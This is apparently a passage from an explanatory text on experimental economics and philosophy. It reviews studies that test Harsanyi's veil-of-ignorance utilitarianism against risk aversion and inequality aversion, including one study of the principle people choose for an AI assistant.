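This result also fits Harsanyi's theory if the students were cautious enough. With square-root utilities, the distribution with a zero would rank slightly above the favourites, but with logarithmic utilities it would rank last. It is harder to explain why students gave 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 a higher average score than 30 for everyone. The two have the same mean, so anyone who is consistently cautious about income should prefer the equal one.

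### Separating caution from concern for equality

A person who chooses an equal society behind a veil of ignorance may dislike inequality or may only fear being poor. Researchers compare choices about societies with choices about private gambles to tell these motives apart.

In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) asked people to choose between imagined societies and between lotteries. They measured caution by relative risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra income loses its value, and found a median between 2 and 3. At 2, doubling someone's income reduces the value of another dollar to a quarter of what it was, and at 3, to an eighth. At 0.5, which corresponds to square-root utility, the value falls to about 71 per cent.

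With that much caution, a plain average of utilities is already very egalitarian. If relative risk aversion is 2, the arrangement of $100,000, $36,000 and $4,000 is only as good as about $10,400 for everyone, compared with $36,000 for everyone under square-root utility.

Most people in the study would also pay something to live in a more equal society, and their caution about risk doesn't explain this. Women and left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality than others. The study's main weakness is that the societies were imaginary, so participants could express a concern for equality without giving up any money.

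*Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2010) reports an experiment with real money. An earlier version of the paper, Hörisch (2008), gives the details. The 167 participants, students at the University of Mannheim, earned about 16 euros on average. Each divided 12 units between a better and a worse position. All the units started in the better position, and half of any amount moved to the worse one was lost, so moving 4 units left 8 in the better position and put 2 in the worse one.

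In the veil version, students divided money between two positions without knowing which one they would get, and another person got the other. The risk version gave them the same gamble, but nobody received the other position's money. A student who cares only about her own payment should therefore make the same choice in both. In a third version, students knew that they had the better position.

On average, students moved 1.61 units when they knew their position, 3.07 in the risk version and 3.48 behind the veil. Caution can therefore explain most of the generosity behind the veil. When all students are compared, the difference between 3.07 and 3.48 could be due to chance. But a comparison of the same students' choices in both versions found a significant difference, which came entirely from the women. Women moved 3.69 units in the risk version and 5.00 behind the veil, while men moved 2.72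 and 2.81. Only about 14 per cent of students chose full equality behind the veil.

According to the earlier version of the paper, these results would have supported Harsanyi if students had moved nothing in the risk version and had behaved the same way behind the veil. The first condition is too strict, because Harsanyi's observer can be cautious about money. Only the second condition tests whether concern for equality goes beyond caution.

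The risk version raises a different problem for Harsanyi, because his explanation of the lottery ticket doesn't fit the students' choices well. Half of each unit moved is lost, so moving one makes sense only if a unit is worth at least twice as much in the worse position as in the better one. Yet 68 per cent of students moved something, and with sums this small, it is hard to believe that the money would be twice as useful to them if they were unlucky.

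Schokkaert and Tarroux describe two similar experiments. Frignani and Ponti gave 192 students in Alicante 24 choices each and estimated how much of the average payment the students would give up to reduce the spread. Heufer and colleagues had 92 students in Xiamen make 40 choices about private risks and 40 behind a veil of ignorance, and for each kind of choice estimated a number comparable to relative risk aversion.

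| Experiment | What the numbers measure | Private risk | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schildberg-Hörisch | Average units moved to the worse position | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Frignani and Ponti | Weight given to the spread of payments | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| Heufer and colleagues | Median aversion to low payments | 1.04 | 1.16 |

The number is slightly higher behind the veil each time, but Frignani and Ponti's difference was not statistically significant. The averages also don't show how much people differed. Heufer and colleagues could detect no difference between the two kinds of choice for 51 of their 92 students. Another 24 gave more to the poorer position behind the veil than their caution explained, and 17 gave less. All three experiments used students, modest payments and only two positions, so they are weak evidence of how people would choose between whole societies.

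### Judging from outside and choosing from inside

Harsanyi's theory also implies that a person should rank societies the same way whether she judges them impartially from outside or expects to occupy a random place in them. Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004), in *Social Welfare, the Veil of Ignorance and Purely Individual Risk*, tested this with Belgian business students. *Measuring economic inequality and inequality aversion* (Bosmans, 2006) gives the fullest account. About 93 students answered each of three versions of a questionnaire. They compared pairs of firms that paid monthly incomes of €500, €1,500 or €2,500.

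In one version, students judged which firm would produce more welfare for 100 graduates. In another, they imagined being one of the 100, with an equal chance of each job. In the last, they considered only their own chances of each income. Nobody's pay depended on the answers.

In each pair, the second firm replaces some of the first firm's middle-income jobs, with 20 top jobs and 5 bottom jobs for every 25 middle ones. If €500 has a utility of 0 and €2,500 a utility of 1, this swap raises the average when €1,500 has a utility below 0.8 and lowers it when the utility is above 0.8. What everyone else earns makes no difference, so someone who averages utilities should accept the swap every time or reject it every time. The table shows how many students accepted it when it affected 25 of the 100 jobs.

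| Income of the other 75 | Outside judges | Behind the veil | Private risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 66% | 77% | 78% |
| €1,500 | 59% | 72% | 69% |
| €2,500 | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The outside judges became much less willing to create five badly paid jobs as the other 75 people became richer. This violates Fleming's condition, because the incomes of people unaffected by the choice changed the result. The students who considered only their own income changed their answers much less, and those behind the veil were in between.

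Only 10 to 13 per cent of students in each version gave answers that fit the expected-utility axioms across all eight questions, compared with the 0.8 per cent expected from random answers. Harsanyi would call the other students irrational, and he would have some support, because students choosing only for themselves did no better. A single slip in the eight questions was also enough to make a student's answers inconsistent with the axioms.

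The difference between outside judges and students behind the veil is less certain than it looks in the table. It was statistically significant for only two of the eight questions. Each student also answered just one version, so we can't tell whether the same person would give conflicting answers.

Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2009) made a similar comparison in *To be or not to be involved*. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, respondents compared lists of incomes for five regions of an imaginary country, either as outside observers or as people with an equal chance of living in each region. The outside observers more often agreed that moving income from a richer region to a poorer one is an improvement. Schokkaert and Tarroux note that students in Israel did not follow the general pattern. An earlier version, *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006), describes systematic differences across respondents'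 cultural backgrounds.

They also report a study in which Pinto-Prades and Abellán-Perpiñán asked 300 residents of the Barcelona area to value states of health, either behind a veil or by choosing how many patients of different kinds to treat. Those who chose between patients gave more importance to preventing deaths, so the finding isn't limited to students or to income.

Harsanyi could reply that the outside judges hadn't thought carefully enough about what it would be like to hold each job. That may be true, but the students behind the veil also had only a short questionnaire. If the disagreement persisted after careful thought, he would need a reason to trust the answers from behind the veil over those of the outside judges, and using the equal-chance assumption as that reason would presuppose what is in dispute.

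### Why some veils favour the total and others the worst-off

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) found that reasoning behind a veil of ignorance led participants to make more utilitarian choices afterwards. This held in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real donation to either a more effective or a less effective charity. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including that participants were just thinking about probabilities or taking someone else's perspective.

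The experiment shows that the veil can change people's minds, but dilemmas about lives are a poor test of averaging against rival principles. Suppose either five people die or one does. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the five are saved and 1/6 if the one is saved. A prioritarian would also save the five, since all six face the same loss. Under maximin, the options are equally bad because someone dies in both.

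In Huang, Bernhard and colleagues' *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, participants decided who should get scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an online study of 414 people and a replication with 1,276, imagining that they didn't know their own age made participants more willing to save younger patients. Older participants went from opposing this policy to supporting it. This is good evidence that the veil reduces self-interest, but it doesn't show that people prefer averaging to giving equality extra weight, because both views can support saving the younger patient. Doing so usually adds more years of life, and it also helps the person who would otherwise have had the shorter life.

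*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants and real payments, in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group with a harvesting task. The assistant could maximise the group's total harvest or give priority to the member in the worst position. People who didn't know their own position chose priority for the worst-off more often than people who did, and their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference.

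The two sets of results are compatible because the choices were different. In the dilemmas about lives, the people affected had similar things at stake, so helping more of them was the obvious way to be impartial. In the harvesting task, participants started from unequal positions and had to decide whether a larger total justified leaving someone worse off than the others. The total was again a quantity of goods, not utility. The researchers told PsyPost (2023) that the study covered only one kind of task and that they would like to see it repeated in more cultures.

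### Choosing for others with nothing at stake

Caution about one's own future can't affect the choices of someone whose pay is fixed. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl, with 90 participants at Maastricht University, in which planners divided €16 between two other people. One received their share for certain, while the other received a gamble with the same expected value as their share. In the riskiest case, that person had a 20 per cent chance of receiving five times their share and otherwise got nothing.

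This is one of the few experiments that compare people's choices with a sum of utilities. The researchers estimated the utilities from planners' beliefs about how much other people dislike risk. In the riskiest case, a planner would maximise the sum by giving €2.67 to the person who faced the gamble, because money does less good for that person. Planners gave that person €5.10 on average. The researchers classified 36 per cent of planners as behaving like utilitarians and 43 per cent as equalising the two people's expected payments. Splitting the money equally is also the easiest choice, so some of the 43 per cent may have had no principle in mind.

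Andreoni and colleagues tested attitudes to fair chances by having students in San Diego allocate lottery tickets to two poor households in Kenya. A computer allocated ten tickets between the households, a student allocated ten more, and one ticket then won $10. If the computer had given one household six tickets, the student could equalise the chances by giving it four. More than 60 per cent of choices equalised the chances. The expected sum of utilities is the same however the tickets are divided, so this shows that people use fairness to break a tie, but not that they would give up any utility for it.

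Some students could change their allocation after learning whether the winning ticket was one of theirs or one of the computer's, and they tended to switch to five tickets for each household. They started afresh instead of keeping to their original plan, as Epstein and Segal thought a fair planner should.

### What a surplus of inequality aversion would mean

Suppose Ann answers three questions about the arrangement that pays $100,000, $36,000 and $4,000. If it is a private gamble, she considers it as good as a certain $36,000. If it is a society in which she will have a random place, she considers it only as good as $30,250 for everyone. If it is a society of strangers, she considers it as good as $25,000 for each of them.

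The fall from $36,000 to $30,250 may reflect the discomfort Ann expects to feel living with such a gap, whichever place she gets. Harsanyi would count that discomfort in her utility unless it is envy, so the average would need no extra term for equality. This is also the easiest way to understand the willingness to pay that Carlsson and colleagues found, since people who would give up income for a more equal society act as if inequality makes them worse off.

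Ann may instead be willing to pay because she thinks the gap is unjust, or because she cares about whoever gets $4,000. Treating these motives as ordinary tastes causes problems for Harsanyi's theory. The observer's choice is supposed to determine which society is morally better, so it shouldn't depend on a moral view she already has. And the average already includes the low utility of the person with $4,000, so adding Ann's concern for that person would count it again, which Ng objected to. Schildberg-Hörisch showed that something besides risk affected women's choices, but her comparison doesn't distinguish between these motives.

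The further fall to $25,000 is harder to explain as a taste, because Ann won't live in the society she is judging. If the strangers mind the gap as much as she does, she already allowed for that in her second answer. She may believe that they mind it more, or she may be counting the same discomfort twice. If neither is true, she thinks inequality is bad even apart from how people feel about it. The Belgian students' answers followed a similar pattern, but they don't show which explanation is right.

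To find out, researchers could use the earlier test for double counting and tell Ann that nobody in the society is bothered by the gap. If she still gives a figure below $36,000, she is making a moral judgement that the average leaves out.

Schokkaert and Tarroux report a survey in which Matthew Weinzierl told American respondents about people's well-being as well as their incomes. One person had lost well-being, apparently because of envy, and about half of the respondents did not accept this as a legitimate reason to compensate that person. Those respondents would presumably agree with Harsanyi that envy shouldn't count, but the other half might not.
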